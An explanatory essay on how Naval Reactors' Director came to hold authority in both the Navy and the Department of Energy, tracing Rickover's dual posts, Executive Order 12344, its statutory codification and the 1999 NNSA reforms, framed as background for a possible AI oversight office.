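# The legal basis of Naval Reactors' authority in the Navy and the Department of Energy, and what an AI oversight office could take from it

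## What Naval Reactors is and how one person came to head it in two departments

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for every nuclear reactor that powers a Navy ship. It directs the design and construction of the reactors, trains the sailors who run them, oversees the reactors at sea and disposes of them when they are retired. The office is part of both the Navy, which owns and sails the ships, and the Department of Energy, a civilian department that owns the laboratories where engineers develop the reactors. A single Director heads the office in both departments. President Reagan set down this arrangement in Executive Order 12344 ("the 1982 order"), which took effect on 1 February 1982, and Congress later gave the order the force of statute.

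Naval Reactors settles the main engineering questions itself and has private contractors carry out its decisions, whereas most regulators write rules and check afterwards whether companies followed them. Anyone who wants the government to hold comparable power over the companies that train the most capable AI models needs to know what that control is based on. Congress can copy a law and an agency can copy a contract, but they can't reproduce whatever depended on Hyman Rickover, the admiral who ran the program for its first 33 years.

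### What the office controls

The current Director, Admiral William Houston, is also Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors in the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy. His April testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (2026), described "cradle-to-grave" responsibility for seven classes of warship, five of submarines and two of aircraft carriers. The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) counted 97 reactors in operation at the end of 2024, most of them aboard 11 carriers and 66 submarines. By April 2026 the ships had traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

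Work on the reactors begins at the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, four government-owned sites that one contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, runs for Naval Reactors. The research and engineering take place at Bettis, in Pittsburgh, and Knolls, in Schenectady, New York, which have nearly 8,000 staff between them. The Kesselring Site in West Milton, New York, has a prototype, a complete working propulsion plant on land, where engineers test new designs and sailors learn to operate a live reactor. Houston told the senators that training there had recently resumed after a refuelling overhaul that took several years. At the fourth site, in Idaho, staff examine used fuel from the ships to compare how a reactor core behaved with its designers' predictions.

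Naval Reactors is also responsible for disposal. Houston estimated the program's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, a significant portion of it for disused buildings that must be demolished. This year the Department of Energy's clean-up office handed back the cleared site of the Idaho prototype for USS *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine.

Naval Reactors oversees the nuclear work at six shipyards but does not run them. Two private yards, Electric Boat in Connecticut and Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, build all the nuclear ships, and four Navy yards share the work of overhauling and refuelling them. The six yards employ about 70,000 people. Headquarters engineers write the standards for the nuclear work, and resident representatives watch it and report back. Houston, the Director, personally led the sea trials of two new submarines in 2025.

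Naval Reactors also trains every reactor operator in the fleet, and Houston personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, a custom he traces back to Rickover. The Department of Energy's *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' DOE Facilities* (2026) describes "central control by a single headquarters organization", which in practice means that a small government staff in Washington makes all the major technical decisions on design, purchasing, operation, maintenance and training.

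### Some legal terms

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the departments and agencies of the executive branch. It binds the officials who work for the President if it stays within the powers the Constitution or Congress has given him. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later President can normally revoke it with a signature.

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress have passed and the President has signed, or that Congress has passed again over his veto. No President can revoke a statute, and unless a court strikes it down, only another statute can change it.

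Codification, in the strict sense, means sorting statutes by subject into the United States Code, the official compilation of federal law. Section 309 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, for example, appears there as section 7158 of title 42, cited as 42 U.S.C. 7158. People also use the word loosely when Congress writes an existing executive order or practice into statute. The Department of Energy uses this looser sense when it describes statutes as "codifying" the 1982 order.

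In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a company supplies the management and workforce under contract. Because the engineers are company employees rather than civil servants, they are outside the government's chain of command, and the government directs them mainly through the contract. Bettis has worked this way from the start, first under Westinghouse, and so has Knolls, which General Electric ran for decades.

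### Why one man needed two posts

The double post goes back to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress gave the development of atomic energy to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The Navy continued to design and build its own ships. A nuclear submarine therefore needed both agencies, because the Navy had no authority to develop a reactor by itself and the Commission had no role in building the hull.

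Rickover was a Navy captain and an engineer. During the Second World War he had run the electrical section of the Bureau of Ships, which designed, bought and maintained the Navy's vessels. In 1946 the bureau sent him, four other officers and three civilians to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn reactor technology from the wartime atomic bomb project. *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (Francis Duncan, 1990), the official history, reports that Rickover quickly decided there that nuclear propulsion demanded strong central control, and that he and his engineers, rather than a contractor, should exercise it. Duncan's account needs some care, because Rickover gave him the assignment and members of Naval Reactors commented on the manuscript. But Duncan had the records, and the submarine officer Edward Beach was frank enough in the book's foreword to rank Rickover among "tyrants".

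Rickover's Navy post came first. On 4 August 1948 Vice Admiral Earle Mills, the chief of the bureau, created a nuclear power branch called Code 390 and put Rickover in charge. *Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974) shows that this post did not give him control of the project. He had spent months bringing Westinghouse into it, but that December the company signed its letter contract for a submarine propulsion plant with the Commission. Under the contract, the Commission's Argonne National Laboratory would supply design data and approve Westinghouse's working drawings. As a Navy officer, Rickover could specify what a submarine needed, but Westinghouse answered to the Commission.

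The Commission set up its half of the office within weeks. In January 1949 it appointed a physicist, Lawrence Hafstad, to head a new division of reactor development. Rickover became chief of the division's new Naval Reactors Branch in February, according to NR-HA's *History of Naval Reactors*, which the office's alumni association publishes. The Navy ordered him to report to the Commission's division, and to the chief of the Bureau of Ships "for additional duty", according to the think tank CSBA, which quotes the orders. On paper, then, his Navy job was secondary to his civilian one.

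Hewlett and Duncan doubt that any of the leaders of 1949 would have chosen such a complicated arrangement if the law and circumstances had given them a choice. Rickover's position was also insecure in both organizations. Mills, who had backed him in the Navy, was tired and in his third year as bureau chief, and other senior officers in the bureau still gave improved diesel engines priority over reactors. At the Commission, Rickover did not personally know the commissioners or the general manager. Hafstad, his new superior there, had to divide scarce materials and skilled people among several reactor projects, so he could not give the submarine project everything it needed.

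### What each post let him do

By 1957 the split had settled into a fairly stable pattern, which Duncan describes in detail.

| | Atomic Energy Commission | Navy, Bureau of Ships |
|---|---|---|
| Rickover's title | Chief, Naval Reactors Branch | Assistant Chief of the Bureau for Nuclear Propulsion |
| His superior | Director of the Division of Reactor Development | Chief of the Bureau, with a direct line to the Secretary of the Navy |
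| Facilities | Bettis, Knolls and the land prototypes | The nuclear power school, the Navy's own shipyards, the offices that bought reactor parts |
| Money | Reactor development and most of the cost of prototypes | Shipboard plants after the first two submarines, plus special naval features |
| Ships in service | Technical oversight for safety | Operation and maintenance |

Because Rickover held posts in both the Commission and the Navy, he could follow a reactor from design to operation aboard ship without handing it over to another agency. A branch chief at the Commission could develop a reactor but had no place in the Navy's hierarchy and no budget for putting reactors into a fleet. The Commission owned the laboratories, the prototypes and the development money, so a Navy bureau officer could only install reactors and keep them running.

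Rickover also merged the two staffs. The Washington office had 126 people in 1957, some on the Commission's payroll and some on the Navy's, and Duncan says a visitor could not readily tell which were which. Time's profile *The Man in Tempo 3* says Rickover wrote letters to himself from one post and answered them from the other so that the files would show the Navy and the Commission in agreement. The Nuclear Museum tells the same story. The selection of ships' officers is a more consequential case, and Duncan documents it.

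The two jobs overlapped on safety. Duncan assigns the safe operation of the reactors to the Commission in one passage and to the Navy a page later. Rickover used the overlap. He argued that he owed the Commission a duty to see that the reactors ran safely, so he had to train the officers and crews who would run them. He also had to interview the officers himself, he said, to judge whether they were capable of the training. Each step is plausible enough on its own, but together they turned a duty to a civilian agency into a claim on the Navy's personnel decisions.

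The issue first came up over the choice of Eugene Wilkinson to command the *Nautilus*, and it ended in a compromise in which the Bureau of Naval Personnel, which assigned officers, nominated candidates and Rickover interviewed them. From then on, an officer whom Rickover turned down could not command a nuclear ship. Many officers thought this was a great deal of authority to give one man. Rickover was also an engineering specialist, and the Navy barred such specialists from command at sea. The Navy seems unlikely to have given him a veto over its captains on the basis of his Navy post alone.

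Members of the program spoke of a "shield" that Rickover had built around them, and Duncan calls the skilful use of the two posts an indispensable part of it. But the posts did not protect Rickover himself. The Navy passed him over for promotion to rear admiral in July 1951 and again in July 1952, although he headed the nuclear program in both agencies at the time. Under the Navy's rules, this meant he would have to retire in 1953. Pressure from Congress and the press saved him. The Senate held up the Navy's list of promotions, the Secretary of the Navy ordered a special selection board, and the board picked Rickover. Congress brought about his later promotions as well. His influence was enormous by the time he reached the normal retirement point in January 1964, but after that he stayed on only through reappointment every two years.

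### The civilian half changes hands

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and moved most of its functions, including Naval Reactors, to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. In 1977 it replaced that agency with the Department of Energy. Either reorganisation could have broken up the program or handed it to the military, but according to Duncan, Congress specifically provided both times that naval nuclear propulsion should remain under civilian control.

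The provision of 1977 is section 309(a) of the Department of Energy Organization Act. Congress amended it in 1999, but the original can easily be reconstructed from Counsel Stack's *Naval reactor and military application programs*, which gives both the current text and the words Congress removed. In the original, Congress transferred the Division of Naval Reactors to the new department as a unit. It described the division as responsible for "research, design, development, health, and safety matters" concerning naval propulsion plants, and for any civilian power reactor programs assigned to it. (Rickover's group had built the country's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and was still in charge of the reactor there.) Congress placed the division under whichever assistant secretary held a particular function on the Act's list, who by the time of the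 1982 order was the assistant secretary for nuclear energy. It also treated the division as an organisational unit established by the Act itself.

Those last words made the civilian half more secure, because a new Secretary cannot simply merge or rename a unit that Congress has established. By mentioning health and safety, Congress also confirmed that the people who developed the reactors would be responsible for their safety, a task it could have given to someone else. Subsection (b) separately transferred the old agency's nuclear weapons work to an assistant secretary with a different set of functions.

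Section 309(a) did not, however, mention the Navy or specify who should head the division or for how long. It also did not require the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy to choose the same person to head their two halves of Naval Reactors. The gap hardly seemed urgent in 1977, since Rickover had held both posts for 28 years.

The Navy half was also reorganized. The Naval Ship Systems Command replaced the Bureau of Ships in 1966 and became the Naval Sea Systems Command in 1974, where Rickover's directorate had the code 08. NR-HA reports that roughly 70 per cent of the command's functions and workforce are moving to new acquisition offices in 2026, with no public word yet on how this will affect Naval Reactors.

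### Rickover's removal

At the end of 1981 the Secretary of the Navy, John Lehman, abruptly announced that Rickover would not be reappointed again. He gave "actuarial" reasons, meaning that Rickover would turn 82 on 27 January. Because Rickover's appointments ran for two years at a time, Lehman could decline to renew the current one and did not need to dismiss him. Rickover retired from the Navy on 31 January 1982.

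Rickover left behind a large program and had groomed no successor. About 40 per cent of the Navy's major combat ships ran on nuclear power by then, and in 1979 he had been in charge of 152 reactors. Beach writes that Rickover had never meant to retire and had removed each potential successor as soon as one appeared. Rickover doubted that the program would succeed without him constantly driving it.

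It is not very clear who wanted to keep the structure and who wanted to take it apart. Beach describes a Navy that opposed on principle anyone building an "empire" inside it, but that had stopped fighting Rickover and was waiting for him to leave. The shipbuilders also had reason to dislike him. Through the 1970s he had accused them of padding their claims against the government, which was still reviewing his allegations of fraud when he left. Many people in both groups might have welcomed a weaker office, but Duncan's account of the handover mentions no plan to split Rickover's two posts. Lehman's stated reason for replacing him concerned his age, not the organisation.

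The evidence for the other side is firmer. The Navy and the Department of Energy agreed on a single successor, Admiral Kinnaird McKee, a submarine commander who had served in Rickover's office in the 1960s. That choice alone kept the Navy and Energy halves of the program together for the time being. McKee promised the House and Senate Armed Services Committees "no reductions in standards, or changes in the proven practices" of the program. The pledge suggests that the committees were worried about both. Two years later, nearly all of Rickover's senior staff were still in their jobs.

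Duncan thought some written definition of the program was essential with Rickover leaving. For 33 years the two departments had been linked through Rickover's appointments in both, and section 309(a) secured only the civilian side. The 1982 order took effect on 1 February, the day McKee took over. It kept both halves of the program under one head and gave him the security of an eight-year term, which Rickover had never had.

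## What Executive Order 12344 says

Two of Rickover's former subordinates prepared the 1982 order. One of them, Admiral James Watkins, described the work in a speech for the program's fiftieth anniversary, printed as the Naval Submarine League's *In Honor of Admiral Hyman George Rickover* (1998). Watkins was commanding the Pacific Fleet in the autumn of 1981 when the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, called him back to Washington to arrange the handover. He asked Bill Wegner, Rickover's former deputy, to help. They went first to friendly members of the two Armed Services Committees and agreed with them to guard against "any raid" on the program's standards and practices. A statute would have taken too long, so they drafted an executive order and matching Defense Department directives.

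Watkins was amazed at how easily the papers got through the Pentagon and the White House. He said Rickover, furious at being forced out, was giving the administration such a hard time that it would have signed almost anything. Watkins told this story 16 years later to a room full of Rickover's admirers, and he may have embellished it. If the story is roughly right, nobody outside the program bargained hard over the wording. The drafters also had only a few months, so an odd difference between two phrases could be deliberate or the result of haste.

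### The preamble and the first four sections

Reagan issued the order on his authority as President and Commander in Chief, not under any power delegated by Congress, so it is an instruction to his own subordinates. The preamble gives the order's purpose as "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program in the past". A preamble doesn't impose duties, but this one helps officials interpret the vaguer phrases that follow, because they can look at what Rickover's office was doing in 1981.

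Section 1 describes an "integrated program" carried out by two organisational units, one in the Department of Energy and one in the Navy. Section 2 fills the gap in section 309(a) by putting the same person in charge of both units, so that their work "may continue in practice under common management".

Section 2 also requires the Director to be qualified by technical background and by experience in naval nuclear propulsion. The experience requirement is more restrictive, because hardly anyone gets that experience except by working for Naval Reactors, serving on a nuclear ship or working for one of the program's contractors. A President who follows the order therefore can't bring in a distinguished engineer from another industry. The Director may be a civilian or a Navy officer, active or retired. Sections 3 and 4 cover appointment, the eight-year term, rank and pay, and section 10 sets the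 effective date.

### The two halves side by side

The other five sections list what the Director does in the Department of Energy (sections 5 and 6) and in the Navy (sections 7 to 9). Sections 5, 7 and 8 each begin with the requirement that a Secretary "shall assign to the director" certain responsibilities. The order therefore gave the Director only powers that at least one Secretary already had in 1982.

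| | Department of Energy (sections 5 and 6) | Navy (sections 7, 8 and 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | "Direct supervision" of Bettis, Knolls, the Expended Core Facility and the prototypes | Supervision of "all technical aspects" of nuclear propulsion work |
| Functions | Everything from research to disposal of propulsion plants, plus any civilian power reactors assigned to the program | Everything from research to disposal of propulsion plants |
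| Safety | Reactor safety and control of radiation, including setting and enforcing standards | The same, "within the Navy" |
| Training | Includes training on the prototypes | Includes the Navy's nuclear power schools |
| Concurrence in choosing people | The Director's own staff, and "personnel" who supervise, operate or maintain the plants | The Director's own staff, and "Government personnel" who do so |
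| Administration | Oversight of security, transport, public information, purchasing, finance and the like | The same |
| Reporting line | To the Secretary of Energy, through an assistant secretary | Directly to the Chief of Naval Operations, in addition to any other Navy assignment |
| Direct access | The Secretary, senior officials, and "personnel" at the plants | The Secretary, senior officials, and "Government personnel" at the plants |

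In the Department of Energy, the Director supervises whole sites. Section 5 names Bettis, Knolls, the prototypes and the Expended Core Facility in Idaho, where staff examine used fuel. These sites exist for the program. NASA (2003), a joint study with the Navy that looked for lessons for human space flight, noted that Bettis and Knolls, the two laboratories, do no unrelated work.

A shipyard or a submarine has many other purposes, so the Navy text is narrower. The Director supervises the technical side of the nuclear propulsion work there, and other officers are responsible for the rest. A chart in NASA's report shows who handles each hazard aboard a submarine. For a reactor accident, Naval Reactors both set the technical requirements and verified compliance. Other Navy offices dealt with flooding, weapons and fire.

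Worker safety shows the practical effect of the difference. According to Naval Reactors' annual *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026), the office alone is responsible for occupational safety at the laboratories. At the Navy's shipyards, it is responsible for radiation safety and other Navy organisations handle the rest, although Naval Reactors helps with any hazard that could affect a propulsion plant. The Director's standards therefore cover a worker's fall from a ladder at Bettis, while another office's standards normally cover the same accident at a Navy yard.

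The division of authority between the two departments is not exact. At Charleston, South Carolina, sailors train on retired submarines moored at a Navy base, and Naval Reactors is also responsible for all worker safety there, within the Navy's safety program. A Secretary or a Navy instruction can therefore give the Director more authority than the minimum in the order.

### "Personnel" and "Government personnel"

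Section 5 gives the Director "assistance and concurrence" in the selection, training, qualification and assignment of people who supervise, operate or maintain naval nuclear plants. In government usage, concurrence means formal agreement, without which the decision can't go ahead. The Director can therefore turn a nominee down, but doesn't necessarily nominate anyone. Rickover had won much the same arrangement in the dispute over the command of the *Nautilus*, and Reagan made it a presidential instruction. In practice the Director has gone further. NASA found that he personally made the final decision on every officer who applied to operate reactors in the fleet.

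The Energy text applies the concurrence to "personnel", while the Navy text applies it to "Government personnel". The same difference appears in sections 6 and 9, on the people to whom the Director has direct access, so it is less likely to be a drafting error.

The drafters seem to have had contractor employees in mind. In 1982 Westinghouse and General Electric employed the staff at Bettis and Knolls, and their people worked alongside sailors at the prototypes. If section 5 had covered only government personnel, it would have missed most of the workforce the Director was supposed to supervise. In the Navy the operators are sailors, and the maintenance crews at the four Navy yards are civil servants, so "Government personnel" covers nearly everyone except the employees of private companies such as Electric Boat and Newport News. On this reading, the order gives the Director a say over who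 runs a prototype for a contractor, but not over whom a private shipbuilder assigns to work on a submarine's reactor plant.

This is an inference from the wording, and Watkins did not discuss the point in his speech. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Office of Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors*, a summary of the Energy duties, repeats "personnel" without the qualifier and doesn't explain its absence. The drafters may instead have been thinking of ships' crews when they wrote the Navy sections, and added "Government" without considering the private yards.

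Whatever its intent, the order's wording has not kept Naval Reactors away from the private companies' staff. Steven Krahn, a former engineer in the office, described its personnel practices in a paper comparing the office with the rest of the Department of Energy. According to Krahn, in *Naval Reactors (NR)*, the laboratories, shipyards and component factories all had resident representatives and were subject to reviews of how they selected, trained and qualified their people. At a private yard, the contract is the most likely basis for such a review.

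The contract probably matters more than the order's wording even at the laboratories, because a presidential instruction to the Secretary of Energy does not by itself oblige a contractor to ask anyone before it promotes an engineer. When Congress created the NNSA in 1999, it provided that employees of the NNSA's contractors are not subject to direction by Department of Energy officials from outside the NNSA, other than the Secretary (*50 USC 2410*). This stops rival officials from directing laboratory staff, but the Director still needs some other basis for telling a contractor's engineer what to do.

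### From research to disposal

The two halves of the order contain almost identical lists of functions. The Energy list covers research, development, design, acquisition, specification, construction, inspection, installation, certification, testing, overhaul, refuelling, operating practices and procedures, maintenance, supply support and "ultimate disposition". It applies to the plants, their components and any special facilities for servicing them. The inclusion of these facilities matters because much reactor work happens outside the big shipyards, at naval bases and aboard tenders, which are ships that repair other ships.

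Each item on the list rules out an argument for excluding the Director. If the order had mentioned only design and safety, a shipyard commander could have said that the timing and method of an overhaul were his to decide, and a supply officer could have bought a cheaper replacement valve without asking. Because the list includes overhaul and supply support, the Director can insist on being involved in both. It also means that the same engineers have to deal with the results of their own choices. If headquarters approves a pump that is hard to reach, it will hear about the problem at every overhaul for decades.

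The drawback is that one office specifies the plant, approves it and certifies that it is fit for use. A single office with every function on the list can be very coherent, but the order itself provides no second office to catch its mistakes. NASA's team admired Naval Reactors, which it thought had built safety so thoroughly into everyone's work that it had no need for a separate safety office. But the team did not recommend that NASA do without one, and suggested that NASA strengthen its independent safety analysis and consider giving independent technical organisations a larger role in critical decisions.

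Official summaries tend to make the grant sound broader than it is. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* refers to Naval Reactors' "total responsibility" for all aspects of nuclear propulsion, and Mueller, Gang and Petit call the Director responsible for "all matters" related to it. Neither phrase comes from the order. Section 5 comes close to that meaning for the Department of Energy, because it covers any naval nuclear propulsion functions the department has. But in the Navy, section 7 is limited to "technical aspects", which leaves the Navy free to decide how many nuclear ships it wants, where to send them and what weapons to put on them.

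### Setting and enforcing safety standards

Sections 5 and 8 make the Director responsible for reactor safety and for controlling radiation in both departments. This includes "prescribing and enforcing standards and regulations" to protect workers, operators, the general public and the environment. The Director therefore decides how safe a naval reactor must be and checks that the people who build and run it comply.

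Rickover had been setting such standards long before the order. The clearest example is the limit on workers' radiation doses. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) gives its history. From 1960 the federal limits were 3 rem per quarter (a rem is a unit of radiation dose) and a lifetime total of 5 rem for each year of age past 18. A 30-year-old with no previous exposure could therefore receive 12 rem in a single year and stay within both limits. In 1967 Rickover's program adopted a flat limit of 5 rem a year. The Atomic Energy Commission followed in 1974, and the limit became binding on the civilian nuclear industry only in 1994.

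The same power allows the Director to relax a standard. In 2022, Naval Reactors dropped the quarterly limit of 3 rem, which it had kept alongside its annual one, saying that strict local controls had made the quarterly limit less necessary. The decision looks harmless, because nobody in the program has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. The program made the decision itself, and the change brought its rules into line with those for civilian reactors.

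The word "regulations" may mislead here. A federal agency making rules for the public normally has to publish a draft and invite comments. Naval Reactors' technical requirements mostly circulate inside the program, and NASA noted that most are classified. Officials, sailors and contractors follow them because of their roles in the program. A company that does no work for the program has no reason to know what they contain.

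### Direct access to both Secretaries

Sections 6 and 9 give the Director a right of direct access to both the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy on matters of naval nuclear propulsion. The Director can take such a matter to either Secretary without first getting permission from the officials in between.

The right of direct access to the Secretary matters most in the Department of Energy, where the Director has always had an official between himself and the Secretary. Under the order he was a Deputy Assistant Secretary, two steps down, and reported through the assistant secretary responsible for nuclear energy. A superior can easily stop the objections of an official at that level, but the right of access lets the Director take them to the Secretary himself. Congress changed the reporting line in 1999. Under *50 USC 2406*, the Director now reports through the NNSA's Administrator,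 and the same sentence of the statute gives him direct access to the Secretary.

In the Navy, the Director belongs to the Naval Sea Systems Command, but section 9 has him report directly to the Chief of Naval Operations "in addition to any other organizational assignments". This phrase is useful when the Navy reorganises its engineering commands, because the Director keeps his line to the Chief of Naval Operations whichever command houses him.

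The Director may also go directly to the people who supervise, operate or maintain the plants, rather than rely on what their superiors choose to pass on. The program has made this contact routine. NASA found that in 2003 the heads of Naval Reactors' field offices and main contractors spoke privately with the Director at least every two weeks, and the captains of nuclear ships wrote to him every quarter, or every month while their ships were in maintenance. When the Director takes a complaint to the Secretary, he is therefore likely to know the details better than anyone who might contradict him.

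The Director's right of access to the two Secretaries is a right to be heard, and neither Secretary has to agree with the Director. The order sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't require a Secretary who overrules the Director to give written reasons. It also has no procedure for resolving disagreements between the Secretaries, who could in principle give the Director opposite instructions. Only the President has authority over both Secretaries, and the order gives the Director no right of access to the President.

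### What the order leaves out

The order does not grant the power to make contracts. The Director is responsible for acquisition and oversees procurement, but the authority to sign an agreement with Westinghouse or Electric Boat, and to spend public money under it, comes from other laws that apply to the two departments. This is a large omission because the government owns the program's laboratories but does not employ most of its engineers. Krahn described Naval Reactors as a customer that sets the standards, approves detailed specifications and has enough expertise to challenge its suppliers. He called this "technical direction", in contrast to the looser "management oversight" in the rest of the Department of Energy. Neither phrase appears in the order, and a customer can give this kind of direction only if it has a contract.

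The order requires the Director to enforce standards, but it provides no fines, no licences for him to suspend and no right to go to court. He can use the ordinary discipline of government service with sailors and civil servants, or refuse to concur in their next assignment. With a company, he has to rely on the contract or another statute. The President could hardly have filled this gap by himself, because creating a new fine for private companies takes an act of Congress.

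The order provides no money. The Director oversees "fiscal management", which means handling the money the program receives, and Congress decides the amount each year. Two departments have to request the funds, so a Secretary who wanted to weaken the program could try to do it through the budget without changing the order.

The Director also does not command ships at sea. He is responsible for "operating practices and procedures", so his office can decide how a crew starts a reactor, how fast it may raise power and what it must do if a pump fails. The fleet decides where the ship goes. If the Director wanted a reactor shut down for inspection while a commander needed the ship on station, he could take the problem to the Chief of Naval Operations or the Secretary of the Navy, but neither of them directs ship operations today. The operational chain of command runs from the President and the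 Secretary of Defense to the regional commanders, and the order gives the Director no right of access to any of them.

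## How Congress gave the order the force of statute

For its first 32 months, the 1982 order depended on the President's continued approval. On 19 October 1984, Congress ended that dependence with one sentence in section 1634 of the Department of Defense Authorization Act, 1985, that year's defense policy law. Under it, the provisions of the order "shall remain in force until changed by law". This remain-in-force clause required later Presidents to respect an arrangement that had begun as a President's instruction to his subordinates.

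Congress has moved the clause twice since then, so documents from different years cite different sections for it. In 1999 Congress also added a second clause.

| Date | Law | What Congress did | Where the clause then stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 October 1984 | Public Law 98-525, section 1634 | Added the clause | Note under 42 U.S.C. 7158 |
| 5 October 1999 | Public Law 106-65, section 3216 | Added a second clause in the law that created the NNSA | Second clause at 50 U.S.C. 2406(c); the first did not move |
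| 24 November 2003 | Public Law 108-136, section 3141 | Renumbered the first clause | 50 U.S.C. 2511 |
| 18 December 2025 | Public Law 119-60, section 3111 | Repealed the first clause and restated it | 10 U.S.C. 6102 |

### One sentence in 1984

The order was not enough by itself, because a later President could revoke it. McKee became Director in February 1982, and his eight-year term was due to run until early 1990. Reagan would have to leave office a year before that, even if he won a second term. If his successor had revoked the order, the rest of McKee's term would have lost its legal basis.

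Watkins and Wegner chose an executive order in 1981 because a statute would have taken too long. By October 1984 Watkins was Chief of Naval Operations. He had consulted members of the Armed Services Committees about the order, and those committees write the defense authorization act each year. The clause may have been the second half of the same plan, but that is a guess based on the timing and the people involved.

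Congress kept the order in force by referring to it in a statute rather than rewriting it section by section. This avoided a negotiation over the wording, such as the difference between "personnel" and "Government personnel". It also meant that Congress adopted the order with all its gaps and gave the Director no new powers. The statute did make his existing powers permanent, because the two Secretaries' obligations to him now rested on an Act of Congress instead of a presidential instruction.

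The clause identifies the order by its number and date, so it seems to preserve only the text of 1 February 1982. If a President amended the order, the changes would not automatically have the same protection. He could probably still give the Director extra duties by a new order if he left the original provisions intact.

### Naval Reactors inside a new agency

In 1999 Congress reorganised the Department of Energy's nuclear weapons work, after suspicions that China had obtained weapons secrets from the department's laboratories. That June a presidential advisory panel under Warren Rudman, a former senator, called the department a "dysfunctional bureaucracy". The panel wanted a separate agency for the weapons work, either inside the department with considerable autonomy or outside it. Some reformers cited Naval Reactors as the model, because it belonged to the same department but had one accountable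 head with his own engineering staff.

The reform could easily have damaged the model. Congress chose an agency inside the department, the NNSA, and put Naval Reactors in it alongside the weapons and nonproliferation programs. The U.S. Code's *Administrator for Nuclear Security*, section 2402 of title 50, gives the head of the agency, the Administrator, authority over all its programs and activities. It now lists 20 examples, including budgets, contracts, safety, security, personnel and public affairs. Section 5 of the 1982 order assigns many of the same subjects to the Director, so without some exception the two officials would have had competing claims.

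In section 2402(b), Congress gave the Administrator authority over everything "except for the functions of the Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors" that the 1982 order specifies. Section 2406 automatically makes the Director under that order the Deputy Administrator, so nobody can appoint someone else to the post.

Under the neighbouring sections of the U.S. Code, beginning with *Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs*, the deputies for weapons and for nonproliferation perform whatever duties the Administrator prescribes, "subject to the authority, direction, and control of the Administrator". Congress left those words out of section 2406. The Director's duties come from the order, and the Administrator can't rewrite them.

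An Administrator could use other parts of the 1999 Act to argue for more authority over the Director. Section 2410(a) makes every officer and employee of the NNSA, including the Director, subject to the direction of the Administrator, the Administrator's designee, or the Secretary acting through the Administrator. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, Congress also formally transferred the national security functions of Naval Reactors to the Administrator, though it required that they be assigned to the Director.

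The second remain-in-force clause, section 2406(c), is the best answer to that case. It keeps the order "in full force and effect until changed by law", "notwithstanding any other provision of this chapter", and that chapter contains all the sections on the NNSA. The order should therefore apply where it conflicts with the general rule about NNSA staff. The Administrator could presumably still direct the Director on a matter outside the order, but the order covers so much that it's hard to think of one.

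The Director's authority over purchasing is less clear. Section 2402(c) makes the Administrator the NNSA's senior procurement executive, the official in charge of an agency's system for buying goods and services, with no exception for Naval Reactors. The order gives the Director "oversight" of procurement for the program. The two officials can work together, but the statute doesn't settle who would prevail in a dispute over purchasing procedures.

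### The new reporting line

The 1999 Act put the Administrator above the Director, replacing the assistant secretary named in section 6 of the order, and Congress amended the 1977 Act to match. The amendment notes in Counsel Stack show that the amendment moved the Division of Naval Reactors from the assistant secretary to the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security, who is also the Administrator. The Director's immediate superior is therefore more senior than before, and is someone whose main business is nuclear weapons.

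Section 2406 repeats the Director's right of access to the Secretary, but not his right under the order to go directly to the people who operate and maintain the plants. He almost certainly keeps that second right, because the order remains in force "except as otherwise specified" in section 2406, and nothing in that section takes the right away. The 1999 Act didn't alter the Navy half of the order.

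When President Clinton signed the Act, he told Energy Secretary Bill Richardson to perform the Administrator's duties himself, which largely defeated the purpose of a separate agency. In October 2000 Congress added section 2409, which bars the Secretary from abolishing, merging or altering any unit of the NNSA, apart from two exceptions elsewhere in the Act. The Administrator may reorganise the NNSA but may not abolish units that Congress has established by law, which include Naval Reactors under the 1977 Act. Neither official could therefore merge Naval Reactors with the weapons programs on his own authority.

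Naval Reactors thus came out of the reform with more protection than the NNSA, the agency partly modelled on it. The NNSA was insulated from officials elsewhere in the department, but section 2402 gives its Administrator no fixed term and lets the Secretary disapprove any policy the Administrator sets for the agency. The Administrator also has no post in a second department, only a seat on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where Defense and Energy officials coordinate weapons work. Congress copied so little of the Naval Reactors model that the NNSA is of limited use as a test of it.

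### Two moves and some stale references

For 19 years the editors of the United States Code printed the first clause as a note under 42 U.S.C. 7158, the section on the Division of Naval Reactors, rather than as its own section. Such a note is as binding as any other part of an Act, but it is easy to overlook.

In 2003 Congress gathered the scattered laws on the Department of Energy's national security programs into one statute, the Atomic Energy Defense Act. The clause became section 4101 of that Act and section 2511 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *War and National Defense*. Congress expected arguments about whether the move changed the meaning of the laws, so it provided that the transfer should not count as "amending, altering, or otherwise modifying the substantive effect" of any provision.

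In December 2025 Congress went further by repealing section 2511 and restating the clause, in the same words, as section 6102 of title 10, the title on the armed forces. Congress has enacted title 10 as law, whereas titles 42 and 50 are only the editors' arrangement of separate Acts, which remain the authoritative text. The clause is therefore now codified in the strict sense, but the order is still only printed as a note. According to the U.S. Code's *Editorial Classification Change Table*, the House's list of such changes, its text moved from a note under the old section to a note under the new one.

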